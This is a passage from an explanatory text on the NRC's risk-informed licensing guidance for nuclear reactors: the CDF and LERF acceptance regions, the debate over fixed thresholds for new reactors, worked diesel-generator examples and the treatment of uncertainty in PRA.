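| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considered, with closer review | Not normally considered | Not normally considered (Region I) |
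| More than 10^-5 | Not normally considered | Not normally considered | Not normally considered (Region I) |

These limits apply to risk averaged over a year, which can hide a brief but large increase. Suppose a plant normally has a CDF of 3 × 10^-5, and the rate rises tenfold while technicians work on a pump. If the work takes one day a year, it adds 2.7 × 10^-4 ÷ 365, or about 7 × 10^-7, to the yearly average. The increase counts as very small, even though on that day the plant is well above the ceiling.

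Commenters on the draft asked for a separate limit on such temporary peaks. The NRC staff agreed that the idea deserved study but deferred it to a later revision. Until then, the staff would use only yearly averages, except for changes to how long the technical specifications allow equipment to be out of service, which had their own guidance. The Commission approved this plan.

The staff also wanted to study separate limits for shutdown. When a reactor is shut down, its containment may be open, in which case core damage is almost equivalent to a large release. But the core also contains less of the radioactive material that causes early deaths. The NRC's commissioners approved more research on shutdown risk but not the work on separate limits, and they kept the same CDF and LERF guidelines for operating and shutdown reactors.

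### A fixed amount or a share of the baseline

The NRC's limits are fixed amounts, so below the ceiling, the same increase is acceptable at a plant with a CDF of 5 × 10^-5 as at one with a CDF of 10^-7. The limit could instead be a percentage of the plant's existing risk.

A single percentage limit for all plants would allow larger increases at the more dangerous ones. With a limit of 10 percent, the hypothetical Plant A could add 2 × 10^-6 to its CDF, while Plant B, which is already above the ceiling, could add 3 × 10^-5.

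The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, used a sliding scale in its 1995 *PSA Applications Guide*. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) The permitted increase was a percentage of the plant's baseline, and the percentage fell as the baseline rose. As an invented example, such a scale might allow an increase of 50 percent at a baseline of 10^-6 and 5 percent at a baseline of 10^-4. Despite its larger percentage, the safer plant could add only 5 × 10^-7, compared with 5 × 10^-6 at the other plant.

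Whether to limit an increase by a fixed amount or a percentage depends on the limit's purpose. A fixed amount is easier to defend if the purpose is to protect the plant's neighbours, because an extra 10^-5 per year in core damage frequency adds the same risk to their lives however safe the plant was before. A percentage works better for preserving the safety that the plant's designers have already achieved, because it measures the increase relative to the plant's existing risk.

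The difference hardly mattered in 1998, when operating reactors had CDFs not very far below the ceiling. At lower baselines it becomes very large:

| Baseline CDF | CDF after adding 10^-6 | CDF after adding 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^-5 | 1.02 times the baseline | 1.2 times the baseline |
| 10^-5 | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 10^-6 | 2 times | 11 times |
| 10^-7 | 11 times | 101 times |

### The problem of very safe new reactors

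By 2009 the NRC was reviewing designs for large light-water reactors with calculated CDFs near the bottom of this table. Most of these designs had a baseline CDF at or well below 10^-6. The NRC staff wrote that at such a plant, an increase of 10^-6 or even 10^-7 would not be small relative to the plant's own risk. They circulated a paper on the problem in 2009 and asked the Commission for a decision in SECY-10-0121, *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2010).

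The staff feared that owners would gradually give up much of the extra safety in the new designs through changes that each stayed within the guide's limits. The Commission had encouraged that extra safety, saying in 1985 that it fully expected designers to make new plants safer against severe accidents than earlier ones. When it certified the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in 1997, it said that owners should not significantly erode the design's added safety, though it admitted that it had no precise numerical definition of that added safety.

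The same thresholds created a problem for inspections. In its Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC decides how strongly to respond to an owner's mistakes partly by calculating how much those mistakes raised CDF or LERF. At a reactor with a very low baseline, performance could get much worse in relative terms before the calculated increase was large enough to trigger a response.

The staff offered the Commission three options. The first was to keep the existing guidance, which would reward companies for building safer reactors with more freedom in operating them, but might let the added safety disappear. The second was to lower the numerical limits for new reactors. This would protect the added safety, but owners of the safest reactors would have less flexibility than owners of older ones, and companies might have less reason to invest in safer designs. The third, which the staff recommended,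 was a compromise: they would work with industry and others to find specific changes to the guidance, which might include a new definition of "small" or additional tests based on defence in depth.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted no change and argued that the existing measures were technically justified for all plants. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, thought it was too early to choose between options but said the public should benefit from safer reactors through stricter limits. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the staff's compromise.

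At an NRC briefing in October 2010, one speaker pointed out that certain boiling water reactors already had CDFs in the low 10^-6 range, overlapping with some new designs, and that no loss of safety margins had appeared at these or other plants. This is some evidence of how owners behave, since they had been free to use the same fixed limits. But these reactors do not represent the most extreme cases, because a CDF of 2 × 10^-6 is still 20 times a baseline of 10^-7.

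### Why the Commission kept the fixed limits

Only one of the five commissioners, George Apostolakis, approved the staff's compromise outright. The other four approved it in part and rejected it in part. Their reasons appear in the NRC's voting record, *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2011).

Several commissioners stressed that the safety goals already defined how safe a reactor needed to be. William Ostendorff and William Magwood recalled that the Commission had faced almost the same question in 1990, when it rejected a staff proposal for a CDF target of 10^-5 for new reactors and kept 10^-4. Kristine Svinicki called the challenge of regulating a safer fleet "a problem worth having". She cited a 2008 statement in which the Commission said that advanced reactors had to provide the same degree of protection as existing ones but did not have to be safer.

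Ostendorff also thought it unfair to change the rules for companies that had planned their reactors on the assumption that the NRC would treat new and old plants consistently. He wanted owners to keep the extra margins, but did not want the NRC to turn industry's own safety targets into requirements. He wrote that the Commission could reconsider if owners significantly eroded the margins.

Magwood doubted that owners would try, because many of the features that made the new designs safer also made them cheaper to run, and other NRC rules would make it hard to change a certified design substantially. The argument about cost applies to removing equipment that saves owners money. But the typical request under Regulatory Guide 1.174 is to test or maintain equipment less often, which can save money at a new reactor as well as an old one.

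In the same vote, Magwood described the safety goals as a floor below which the NRC does not let a plant operate. This conflicts with the Commission's position in 2000 that they are goals and not limits. If the goals are a minimum, the owner of a new reactor has done enough by staying above it, but it is easier to ask why a reactor that can be much safer should be allowed to get worse if the goals are only a benchmark.

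Apostolakis questioned the baselines themselves. The calculated CDFs of new reactors were as much as 1,000 times lower than those of existing plants, but they did not include earthquakes, tornadoes and other external events that depend on the site. Adding these could raise the figures significantly, as could operating experience and studies by independent groups. He noted that analysts had recognised the importance of external events at existing plants only in the early 1980s, and of accidents at low power and during shutdown several years later.

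Magwood and Svinicki took this as a reason to wait, because the problem might shrink as the risk estimates rose. If the true baseline is 10^-5 instead of 10^-7, an increase of 10^-5 doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by about 100. Apostolakis still wanted the staff to look for ways to prevent a significant loss of safety. He thought the NRC should know about large changes in a new reactor's risk and not rely on traditional engineering requirements alone.

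The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, supported a full review of the guidance. He wrote that the safety goals are relative to society's other risks, so the figures derived from them might need to fall if other industries had become safer, even if the goals stayed the same.

On 2 March 2011 the Commission told the staff to keep using the existing guidance for new reactors while doing more analysis. According to SECY-12-0081, the NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012), the Commission reaffirmed that the safety goals, Regulatory Guide 1.174 and its numerical measures were sufficient for new plants. It said that reactors with larger safety margins should have more operational flexibility than current ones, which would let the NRC concentrate on significant safety problems. It also ordered tabletop exercises in which staff and industry would work through realistic cases under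 the existing rules.

### What the tabletop exercises found

The staff held the exercises with industry and other outside participants between May and October 2011. For licence changes, they examined how owners of new reactors might use risk calculations to inspect pipes and test equipment less often, extend repair times, and relax special requirements for less important components. They also discussed Regulatory Guide 1.174.

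They found no potentially significant loss of the new designs' extra safety, so they proposed no changes to the numerical limits. They credited controls outside the risk calculation, such as fixed maximum repair times, defence-in-depth requirements, expert panels and performance monitoring.

This result supports keeping the fixed limits, but only together with those other controls. The exercises suggested that an owner would have difficulty getting a hundredfold increase approved, not that such an increase would be acceptable. The evidence also comes from exercises carried out before any of the new reactors had an operating record in the United States, and the staff reached their conclusion after the Commission had reaffirmed the goals.

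Fixed thresholds worked less well for inspections. The staff took real problems from existing plants and worked out how the NRC would respond to similar problems at a new reactor. The thresholds could still trigger a stronger response, but probably only if a single cause disabled several systems or important equipment was out of service for a long time. The process did not always ensure an adequate response to the deterioration of passive components, which work without pumps or operator action. An existing index of safety-system performance would be largely ineffective for the new designs.

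The NRC staff still considered the risk thresholds appropriate, but recommended adding triggers that did not depend on the calculated increase. For example, inspectors might respond whenever equipment had been out of service for too long, a barrier against release had weakened or the same failure kept recurring. In his vote, Ostendorff had suggested dividing each change in a new reactor's CDF by the reactor's baseline and following the trend. This would have added a proportional measure for monitoring a plant's performance and kept the fixed limits on licence changes.

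The staff also had to reconcile two measures of large releases. The NRC still looks for a large release frequency below 10^-6 per year when it certifies a new design, whereas Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses large early release frequency (LERF). The staff recommended switching to LERF by the time the owner first loads fuel, and then no longer using large release frequency. A new reactor would therefore meet one standard for design certification and a looser one, covering fewer kinds of release, when its owner later asked to change the licence.

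When the NRC revised the guide in 2018, it added a discussion of new reactors but kept the fixed limits on increases.

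## Placing a proposed change on the chart

An owner needs up to four numbers to place a change on the chart: the plant's baseline CDF and LERF, and the amount the change would add to each. The chart has one version for CDF and one for LERF, each with the baseline on the horizontal axis and the increase on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, with each major division marking a tenfold increase in frequency.

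Region III is a strip across the full width of the bottom of the chart. Region II is directly above the left part of that strip and stops at the ceiling. Region I fills the rest of the chart, above and to the right of Region II.

### The decision rule

| Result | Change in CDF per reactor-year | Change in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Below zero | Below zero | Considers it at any baseline |
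| Region III | Increase of less than 10^-6 | Increase of less than 10^-7 | Considers it whether or not the owner has calculated the total |
| Region II | Increase of 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Increase of 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below the ceiling (10^-4 for CDF, 10^-5 for LERF) |
| Region I | Increase of more than 10^-5, or of more than 10^-6 at a plant above the ceiling | Increase of more than 10^-6, or of more than 10^-7 at a plant above the ceiling | Does not normally consider it |

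The chart does not show decreases in risk because a logarithmic scale cannot include zero or negative numbers. A request that the NRC "considers" must still satisfy the other four principles before approval.

A change must pass on both CDF and LERF. A plant with a CDF of 4 × 10^-5 and a LERF of 1.2 × 10^-5 is well below the CDF ceiling but slightly above the LERF ceiling. Its owner could not normally make a change that added 2 × 10^-7 to LERF, even if the change had almost no effect on CDF.

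The kind of change determines whether the CDF or the LERF limit is harder to meet. Every LERF limit is a tenth of the matching CDF limit, so a change reaches the LERF limit first if more than one in ten of the core damage accidents it adds would cause a large early release, and the CDF limit first if fewer would. Testing a valve that seals the containment less often might leave CDF unchanged, in which case only the LERF limit matters.

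The regions also determine how much work the owner must do. For a decrease in risk, the NRC expects that the owner can usually argue from an understanding of what contributes to the plant's risk, without a detailed calculation. A Region II request needs an assessment of the plant's total CDF and LERF, which need not be assessed in detail for Region III. Owners therefore have a practical reason to keep a change below 10^-6 even when their plant is well under the ceiling.

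### From a proposal to an increase in risk

Before calculating the increase in risk, the owner has to work out which parts of the PRA the change affects. The NRC's *Review of Risk Information Used to Support Permanent Plant-Specific Changes* (2007), which contains instructions for the agency's reviewers, lists many questions for this step. They include whether the change could introduce a new kind of initiating event or make several components fail together, whether it alters how often a component fails or how long the component is out of service, and whether it gives operators a new task or less time for an old one.

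Some proposed changes are hard to place on the chart because their effect on risk is hard to quantify. For example, an owner might want to relax quality-assurance requirements for a large group of components, and nobody may know how much more often those components would then fail. The owner can rank the components by their importance to the plant's risk and propose relaxing the requirements only for the less important ones. The owner must still estimate how bad the effect could be, for example by assuming higher failure rates and running the model again.

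An owner with only a Level 1 PRA has a figure for CDF but none for LERF. The NRC lets the owner use simplified event trees (diagrams that branch at each success or failure) to sort core damage accidents by whether they would cause a large early release. Owners may use this shortcut only if the plant is not close to the guidelines.

### A worked example with two diesel generators

This example extends the earlier storm example, with different values for the generators. All figures are invented. The plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, and the chance that nobody restores it in time is 0.1. Each of the two diesel generators is unavailable with probability 0.03, because it has failed or technicians are working on it. Shared causes disable both with probability 0.001.

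The owner wants to allow longer repairs, which would raise each generator's unavailability to 0.038. The extra 0.008 is about 70 hours a year for each generator.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One generator unavailable | 0.03 | 0.038 |
| Both unavailable independently (the square of that figure) | 0.0009 | 0.001444 |
| Both disabled by a shared cause | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of having neither generator | 0.0019 | 0.002444 |
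| Multiplied by 0.03 per year and by 0.1 | 5.7 × 10^-6 | 7.3 × 10^-6 |

ΔCDF is the difference between the last two figures, about 1.6 × 10^-6 per reactor-year. If a tenth of these accidents cause a large early release, ΔLERF is about 1.6 × 10^-7. Both increases fall within the Region II range.

The chance that both generators are independently unavailable rises by 60 percent, but the accident frequency rises by only 29 percent because the calculation holds the shared-cause figure constant. That assumption suits longer repairs but is poorly suited to less frequent testing, which could leave a fault that affects both generators hidden for longer. If the shared-cause figure also rose, from 0.001 to 0.0012, ΔCDF would be 2.2 × 10^-6.

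Suppose two plants have these generators and both owners make the same request. Plant C has a CDF of 4 × 10^-5 and a LERF of 4 × 10^-6. Both totals are below their ceilings, so the request is in Region II and the NRC would consider it. Approval would raise each total by about 4 percent.

Plant D has a CDF of 1.3 × 10^-4, which is above the ceiling. An increase of 1.6 × 10^-6 puts its request in Region I, so the NRC would not normally consider it, whatever the plant's LERF.

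If Plant D's owner asked for half the extra repair time, each generator's unavailability would rise only to 0.034. ΔCDF would then be about 7.7 × 10^-7 and ΔLERF about 7.7 × 10^-8, both in Region III. So in this case the ceiling roughly halves the extra repair time the owner can request.

### Blurred boundaries and shading

The NRC deliberately blurred the lines between the regions and describes the numbers as indicative. It wants to keep its discretion, and a PRA is too approximate to show for certain which region a change belongs in.

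An owner can use factors missing from the PRA to argue that a Region I change should be treated as Region II, or a Region II change as Region III. Plant D's owner might show that the PRA left out the chance of operators repairing a generator during a blackout, which would make the calculated risk increase too high. It might also argue that allowing more time for repairs would let technicians work more thoroughly, a benefit the PRA doesn't include. The NRC expects an owner who makes such arguments to look equally hard for missing harms, such as extra work for operators. If the owner promises a compensating measure, such as a portable generator, the PRA has to include it.

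Only the NRC has the discretion to accept a result slightly above the guidelines. Under the programmes that let owners approve certain changes themselves, an owner cannot approve a change with such a result but can send it to the NRC for review.

The closer a result is to a boundary on the chart, the darker the shading and the more closely the NRC will examine the request. Technical reviewers examine the risk analysis, while managers consider matters that a PRA cannot capture. If a result approaches or slightly exceeds a guideline, the owner should explain which accidents account for most of the risk and how realistic the estimates for them are. It should also compare the benefit of the change with the added risk and consider whether a version with a smaller increase would be practical. The NRC also wants to see the plant's operating record, the burden on its staff, and how earlier changes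 have affected its risk over time.

Because scrutiny increases gradually, the line at 10^-6 matters less than it appears to at a plant well below the ceiling. Increases of 9 × 10^-7 and 1.1 × 10^-6 would both get a fairly close review, although only the larger one requires an assessment of the baseline. The line matters far more at Plant D, where the NRC will consider requests for increases below it but normally won't consider larger ones.

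Blurring the boundaries also helps when a change would take a plant just over the ceiling. The chart plots the CDF before the change, so a plant at 9.5 × 10^-5 could propose an increase of 8 × 10^-6, fall in Region II, and finish at 1.03 × 10^-4. This request is close to two boundaries, so the owner could expect the most demanding review that Region II allows.

### When a plant seems to be well above the ceiling

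Even for a Region III request, the NRC looks for signs that total CDF or LERF may be considerably above the ceiling, and it gives three examples. An analysis that covers only some kinds of accident may already give a CDF significantly above 10^-4 or a LERF significantly above 10^-5. A margins analysis, which estimates how severe an earthquake or other hazard the plant could withstand, may have found a possible weakness. Or the plant's operating history may suggest a safety problem.

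If there is such a sign, the owner may have to justify not reducing CDF or LERF before the NRC will consider the change. The NRC does not define "considerably", so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the term covers Plant D, which is 30 percent above the CDF ceiling. If the proposed increase is close to a guideline, Plant D's owner should still discuss whether reducing the total is practical, because that expectation applies to any plant that seems to be above the ceiling.

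The NRC's instructions to reviewers are somewhat stricter. They call for the owner of a plant in Region III to show that there is no sign of total risk far above the ceiling. Owners of plants that do not meet the CDF or LERF objectives should also look for safety improvements to make alongside the proposed change.

This puts some of the burden on the owner, which is better than waiting for a reviewer to notice a problem. It is still a weak test of total risk, because an owner who has never studied earthquakes or shutdown accidents in detail may truthfully report no sign that the total is high.

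### Combining increases with reductions

An owner can submit several changes in a combined change request and ask the NRC to judge their net effect on risk. If every change in the package reduces risk, a qualitative argument may be enough. If any change increases risk, the owner must calculate each change's contribution and address its uncertainty. NRC reviewers compare the combined effect with the chart, but they also judge each change separately on defence in depth and safety margins.

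Plant D's owner could use such a package to get the full 70 hours. Suppose it installs larger batteries that keep a steam-driven cooling pump running for longer. Crews then have more time to restore power, and the chance that they fail drops from 0.1 to 0.075. With the longer generator repairs included, the frequency of the accident becomes:

0.03 per year × 0.002444 × 0.075 = 5.5 × 10^-6 per year.

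This is slightly below the original 5.7 × 10^-6. The package as a whole reduces CDF, so the NRC can consider it even though the plant is above the ceiling.

The two changes are also related, as the NRC says changes in a package should be. Changes can be related, for example, because they affect the same system, safety function or group of accident sequences, or because they are of the same type, such as several changes to repair times. The NRC does not rule out unrelated changes, but it tells its reviewers to evaluate the risk of changes that are not closely related individually. An owner can therefore include an unrelated improvement in a package but cannot use it to offset a risk increase.

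Suppose Plant D's owner leaves out the batteries and instead offers to strengthen the anchors of a water tank, which would reduce the CDF from earthquakes by 2 × 10^-6. The calculated total CDF would still fall by about 4 × 10^-7. But the NRC objects to offsetting an increase in risk from likely initiating events with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones, even if both involve the same safety function. Its example is an increase in risk from ruptured steam generator tubes, offset by an improvement against earthquakes. Losing grid power once in 33 years is also much more likely than an earthquake strong enough to damage the tank.

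One reason for this rule is that the estimates may be wrong. Suppose the grid fails 0.06 times a year, twice as often as the analyst assumed. In the package with batteries, the increase and the reduction both double, so the package still lowers CDF. In the package with the tank, the longer generator repairs add 3.3 × 10^-6 while the stronger anchors still remove 2 × 10^-6, so the package raises CDF by 1.3 × 10^-6 instead of lowering it.

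NRC reviewers also object to offsetting one large increase with many small reductions. Ten reductions of 10^-6 would more than cancel an increase of 9 × 10^-6, but the plant could end up with one new accident sequence that dominated its risk, and the NRC prefers risk to be spread over many contributors. A package should therefore not make an already significant accident sequence more likely, turn a minor one into a significant one, or create a significant new one. Taken strictly, these conditions leave limited room for offsets. An owner can add a little risk to minor sequences, or offset an increase in a sequence's frequency with a decrease in the same sequence, as the package with batteries does.

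The staff also expect a package to bring a safety benefit, such as simpler operation or more attention to the most important equipment. The changes in a package remain linked after approval. If Plant D's owner later wanted to remove the new batteries, it would have to show whether the longer generator repairs were still acceptable without them, and say what it would do if they were not. An owner might instead split one large change into smaller requests, which is one reason to track the cumulative increase in risk.

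### Changes that affect a reactor during shutdown

The guidelines for operating reactors also apply during shutdown, but the LERF guideline is hard to use when work leaves the containment open. For these periods, the NRC lets owners replace the LERF guideline with a stricter ceiling on baseline CDF, such as 10^-5 per reactor-year, or propose another substitute that serves the same purpose.

The figure of 10^-5 is sensible because it equals the LERF ceiling, and CDF equals LERF if every core damage accident leads to a large release. But the NRC does not suggest matching limits for the increase. By the same reasoning, ΔCDF during these periods should meet the LERF limits of 10^-7 and 10^-6. An increase of 4 × 10^-7 from work with the containment open would then fall in Region II, although it counts as very small on the ordinary CDF chart.

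### Temporary conditions and one-time changes

As in the earlier example of a pump repair, a yearly average can hide a temporary peak. While technicians repair one of the generators in the example, the plant depends on the other, which is unavailable with probability 0.03. The frequency of the accident during the repair is:

0.03 per year × 0.03 × 0.1 = 9 × 10^-5 per year.

This is about 16 times its usual value and brings Plant C's total CDF to about 1.2 × 10^-4 during the repair.

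The NRC does not forbid such conditions, since no plant could maintain its equipment without them. An owner that wants to enter one more often or stay in it longer must justify the change and show that the plant keeps its defence in depth. If staff procedures would make up for missing equipment, the owner should show that this will happen rarely enough, or that the time allowed for the repair is proportionate to the problem. Owners who use risk calculations to extend repair times must also run a programme for managing the risk of each plant configuration. For instance, staff would check what other equipment is already unavailable before voluntarily taking a generator out of service.

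Regulatory Guide 1.177 gives separate guidance on repair times. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), the guide's first revision, distinguishes permanent changes, which apply every time the situation arises, from one-time changes, which cover a particular condition for a specified period. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced a second revision, which supplements Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174 and separates temporary from permanent extensions of repair times.

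One-time changes fit the chart poorly because they do not permanently raise the plant's yearly risk. If Plant C's owner needed 14 extra days to rebuild one generator, the repair would raise the probability of core damage once, by about 3 × 10^-6. A permanent change that added 3 × 10^-6 to CDF would add that probability every year for the rest of the plant's life.

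## Allowing for uncertainty in the risk estimates

The examples so far have used a single CDF for each plant and a single ΔCDF for each change. A real PRA produces a range of possible values, and its analysts know that it omits some accidents. An NRC reviewer therefore must judge whether the calculated number is reliable enough for the decision. A rough estimate will do for an increase of about 10^-8, but a reported total CDF of 9 × 10^-5 needs much better support.

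A July 1991 letter to NRC chairman Ivan Selin complained that agency staff quoted core damage probabilities to three significant figures. According to the letter, even the first figure in most PRAs was not accurate enough to play an important part in a decision. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also complained that staff used PRA inconsistently, and a survey of NRC staff generally confirmed this.

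### Parameters, models and missing accidents

The NRC's handbook on the subject, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), covers three types of uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. Failures are rare, so data are scarce, and analysts cannot always tell from maintenance records whether a fault would have disabled the equipment in an accident. They therefore give each input a probability distribution, and software samples from these distributions many times to produce a distribution for CDF.

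Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something. For example, they have disagreed about how the seals in a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Analysts sometimes include several models and weight each by how credible they find it, as they do for earthquake frequencies. More often they choose one model and check how much the result would change under another. If experts have reviewed a model and widely adopted it, the NRC may accept it as a consensus model, in which case the owner need not test alternatives.

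Completeness uncertainty comes from accidents the model leaves out. An owner may not have modelled accidents during shutdown, or fires started by earthquakes. Analysts have no accepted way to calculate some influences, such as how well a plant's organisation performs. Other failures are missing because nobody has thought of them, and for these the NRC relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring.

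### Why shared failure data raises the mean

Parameter uncertainty can raise the average result as well as widen the range around it. In the earlier example, each of two generators was unavailable with probability 0.03, so both were independently unavailable with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Now suppose the analyst is unsure of the 0.03 and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. The generators are the same type and the analyst uses the same data for both, so whichever figure is right applies to both. The average chance of losing both is:

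(0.01² + 0.05²) ÷ 2 = 0.0013.

This is 44 percent higher than 0.0009, although the average for each generator is still 0.03. The generators fail independently in this calculation, but an error in the estimate for one is also an error in the estimate for the other. Analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The mean of a quantity's square equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so the effect grows with the uncertainty. It also grows when an accident requires more than two similar components to fail.

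Drouin and colleagues use published data to give an example of two valves, each with a mean failure probability of 1.5 × 10^-3. Multiplying the two means gives 2.3 × 10^-6 for the failure of both, but the correct mean is 6 × 10^-6, about 2.7 times as high. This kind of underestimate can also cause software to drop an accident sequence because its frequency appears to be below the truncation limit.

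The effect on ΔCDF depends on how the change alters the generators' unavailability. If longer repairs add a known 0.008 to each generator's unavailability, the uncertainty raises the plant's total CDF but leaves ΔCDF at 1.6 × 10^-6. If the change instead multiplies each generator's unavailability by the same factor, raising the average from 0.03 to 0.038, ΔCDF rises to 2.4 × 10^-6. An owner may ignore the correlation only after showing that it is unimportant to the decision.

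### Mean, percentile or both

Once the analyst has a distribution for CDF, the NRC needs a rule for comparing it with a limit. *Acceptance Guidelines and Consensus Standards for Use in Risk-Informed Regulation* (SECY-97-221; Callan, September 1997) set out three options for the Commission.

The NRC could compare the mean with the limit. This is simple and suits a decision-maker who is not averse to risk, but it ignores most of the information in the distribution.

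The Commission could instead require the analyst to be, for example, 95 percent confident that the true value is below the limit. This is intuitively appealing, but the result depends on the upper tail of the distribution, whose shape is partly arbitrary, and the Commission would have to choose a confidence level.

The last option was to compare the mean with one limit and the 95th percentile with a higher one, perhaps 10^-3 for CDF. The NRC office that regulates nuclear materials already used this approach. It allows for some tolerance around a limit, but the Commission would have to set the second limit.

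Callan illustrated the difficulty with two simplified distributions, both with a mean CDF of about 10^-4:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely value | 5.3 × 10^-5 (95 percent) | 7.5 × 10^-5 (80 percent) |
| Less likely value | 10^-3 (5 percent) | 2 × 10^-4 (20 percent) |
| Confidence that CDF is below 10^-4 | 95 percent | 80 percent |

The mean does not distinguish between them. The first would pass a 95 percent confidence test and the second would fail, even though the first has a one-in-20 chance that the plant is at ten times the ceiling. Adding a limit of 10^-3 on the 95th percentile would not help, since both would pass. To choose between them, a regulator has to decide how much worse it is to exceed the ceiling by a factor of ten than by a factor of two.

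In SECY-97-287 (December 1997), NRC staff found no clear theoretical advantage in any of the options and recommended using the mean. Their main reason was that the limits came from the Commission's safety goals, which the Commission had intended to be compared with means. Changing the test would have meant reconsidering the limits. The staff also thought they could accept less confidence in the PRA because it was only one of several inputs to the decision.

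The staff reported that in typical PRAs the mean lay at about the 70th to 80th percentile of the distribution. The mean is above the median because a few very high possible values pull it up. By the analyst's own estimate, a plant with a mean exactly at the ceiling therefore has a 20 to 30 percent chance that its true risk is above the ceiling, even without counting accidents the PRA leaves out.

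A 95 percent confidence test against the same ceiling would have been much stricter. Analysts often use the lognormal distribution, which is skewed, for failure rates. If the distribution is lognormal and the mean is at the 70th to 80th percentile, the 95th percentile is three to four times the mean. A plant would then need a mean CDF of about 3 × 10^-5 or less to pass.

The staff also considered requiring a single distribution covering every source of uncertainty. They rejected this because it would take a lot of work and the result would still depend on each analyst's opinions, which reviewers would find harder to see. They preferred to use mean values for uncertainties that analysts can readily quantify, and to test the other important assumptions separately.

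### What a very small increase leaves unexamined

Another way to deal with an uncertainty is to keep it from affecting the decision. Callan cited the rule on very small increases, which was only an idea at the time, as one way to do this. The owner of a plant with no shutdown PRA, for example, can propose a change that affects only equipment not needed during shutdown. The missing part of the PRA then has no bearing on ΔCDF.

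A very small increase in risk can therefore be judged from the part of the model that the change affects. This is one of the most useful features of the guidelines, because an owner can often estimate a small difference well without having a good estimate of the total. For a larger increase, the owner also has to defend the estimate of total risk, including the risk from accidents unrelated to the change.

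Besides leaving the total unexamined, this approach can underestimate the increase if the affected equipment matters in accidents that the model omits. Plant D's owner, for example, could request half the extra repair time for its generators, which gave a ΔCDF of 7.7 × 10^-7. Suppose the PRA leaves out earthquakes, and that once in 1,000 years an earthquake cuts off grid power for so long that nobody can restore it in time. The longer repairs raise the chance that both generators are unavailable by 0.000256, so these earthquakes add:

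0.001 per year × 0.000256 = 2.6 × 10^-7 per year.

The true ΔCDF is then slightly over 10^-6. Because Plant D is above the ceiling, the request moves from Region III to Region I. The owner needs to look for every accident in which the generators matter, including those missing from the PRA.

### Judging whether a PRA is good enough

The NRC judges a PRA by its scope, its level of detail, the soundness of its methods and how well it represents the plant as built and operated. The requirements become stricter as the decision relies more heavily on the results, so a PRA may be acceptable for one request and not for another.

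The guidelines call for a comparison with the risk from all hazards and operating modes, but the owner does not have to model each one in full. The owner can leave one out after showing that including it would not change the decision. Sometimes a qualitative argument is enough, as with avalanches at a desert site. Otherwise the owner can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate, for example by assuming that any fire in a room destroys everything in it. If the omitted hazard could affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a PRA standard for it, Commission policy since 2004 has been that the owner should use a PRA that meets the standard.

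Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes one way to show that a PRA is acceptable. According to the 2018 version of Regulatory Guide 1.174, Regulatory Guide 1.200 endorses a 2009 standard from two engineering societies, which covers CDF and LERF while the reactor is producing power. Standards for shutdown and for full Level 2 PRAs were still under development in 2018. The 2009 standard has three grades for each part of a PRA, based on its detail, realism and use of data from the plant. The NRC expects the middle grade to be enough for most requests.

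Regulatory Guide 1.200 also covers the industry's peer reviews, in which PRA specialists who did not build the model check it against the standard. These reviews can find mistakes and unusual assumptions, but they are less likely to find a problem the whole profession has overlooked, because the reviewers have similar training and use the same standard.

### Adding results of unequal realism

Adding the mean results for equipment failures, fires, earthquakes and other hazards is mathematically correct, but the estimates may not be equally realistic. Fire analysts, for example, may assume that some safety systems won't work because tracing all their electrical cables would take too much work. This makes the calculated fire risk too high.

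Suppose an owner calculates a CDF of 2 × 10^-5 from equipment failures, 3 × 10^-5 from earthquakes and 6 × 10^-5 from fires. The total, 1.1 × 10^-4, is above the ceiling. If tracing more cables reduces the fire estimate to 3 × 10^-5, the total falls to 8 × 10^-5 and the owner can propose a Region II change.

This refinement is legitimate, but the owner has a strong incentive to correct pessimistic estimates and much less to look for optimistic ones. A total that falls just below the ceiling after several such corrections deserves particular scrutiny. Drouin and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers the result for each hazard as well as the total, so they can see which estimates matter most.

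Estimating some risks more realistically than others also causes a problem when owners rank equipment by its share of the total risk. Overestimating the fire risk makes equipment that protects against other accidents seem less important, and the owner may then propose relaxing the requirements for that equipment.

### Testing assumptions near a boundary

When a result is close to a boundary, the owner should identify the assumptions that could move it across and recalculate with reasonable alternatives. Under the standard, an alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. The NRC does not expect an exhaustive search.

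The ΔCDF of 7.7 × 10^-7 for Plant D's half-length extension, for example, assumes a 0.1 chance that nobody restores power in time. That chance depends partly on how long the plant's batteries last, which depends on how quickly operators switch off unnecessary equipment. If an equally sound analysis gave 0.15, ΔCDF would be 1.15 × 10^-6, and the increase would no longer qualify as very small.

The NRC expects a change to stay generally in the same region under reasonable alternative assumptions. If it does not, the owner can refine the analysis, reduce the change, add a compensating measure or monitor the equipment more closely. Testing alternative assumptions is more informative than reporting a percentile because it identifies the assumption on which approval depends. But it works only if someone thinks to question the right assumption, and the owner wants the change approved.

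### The Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism

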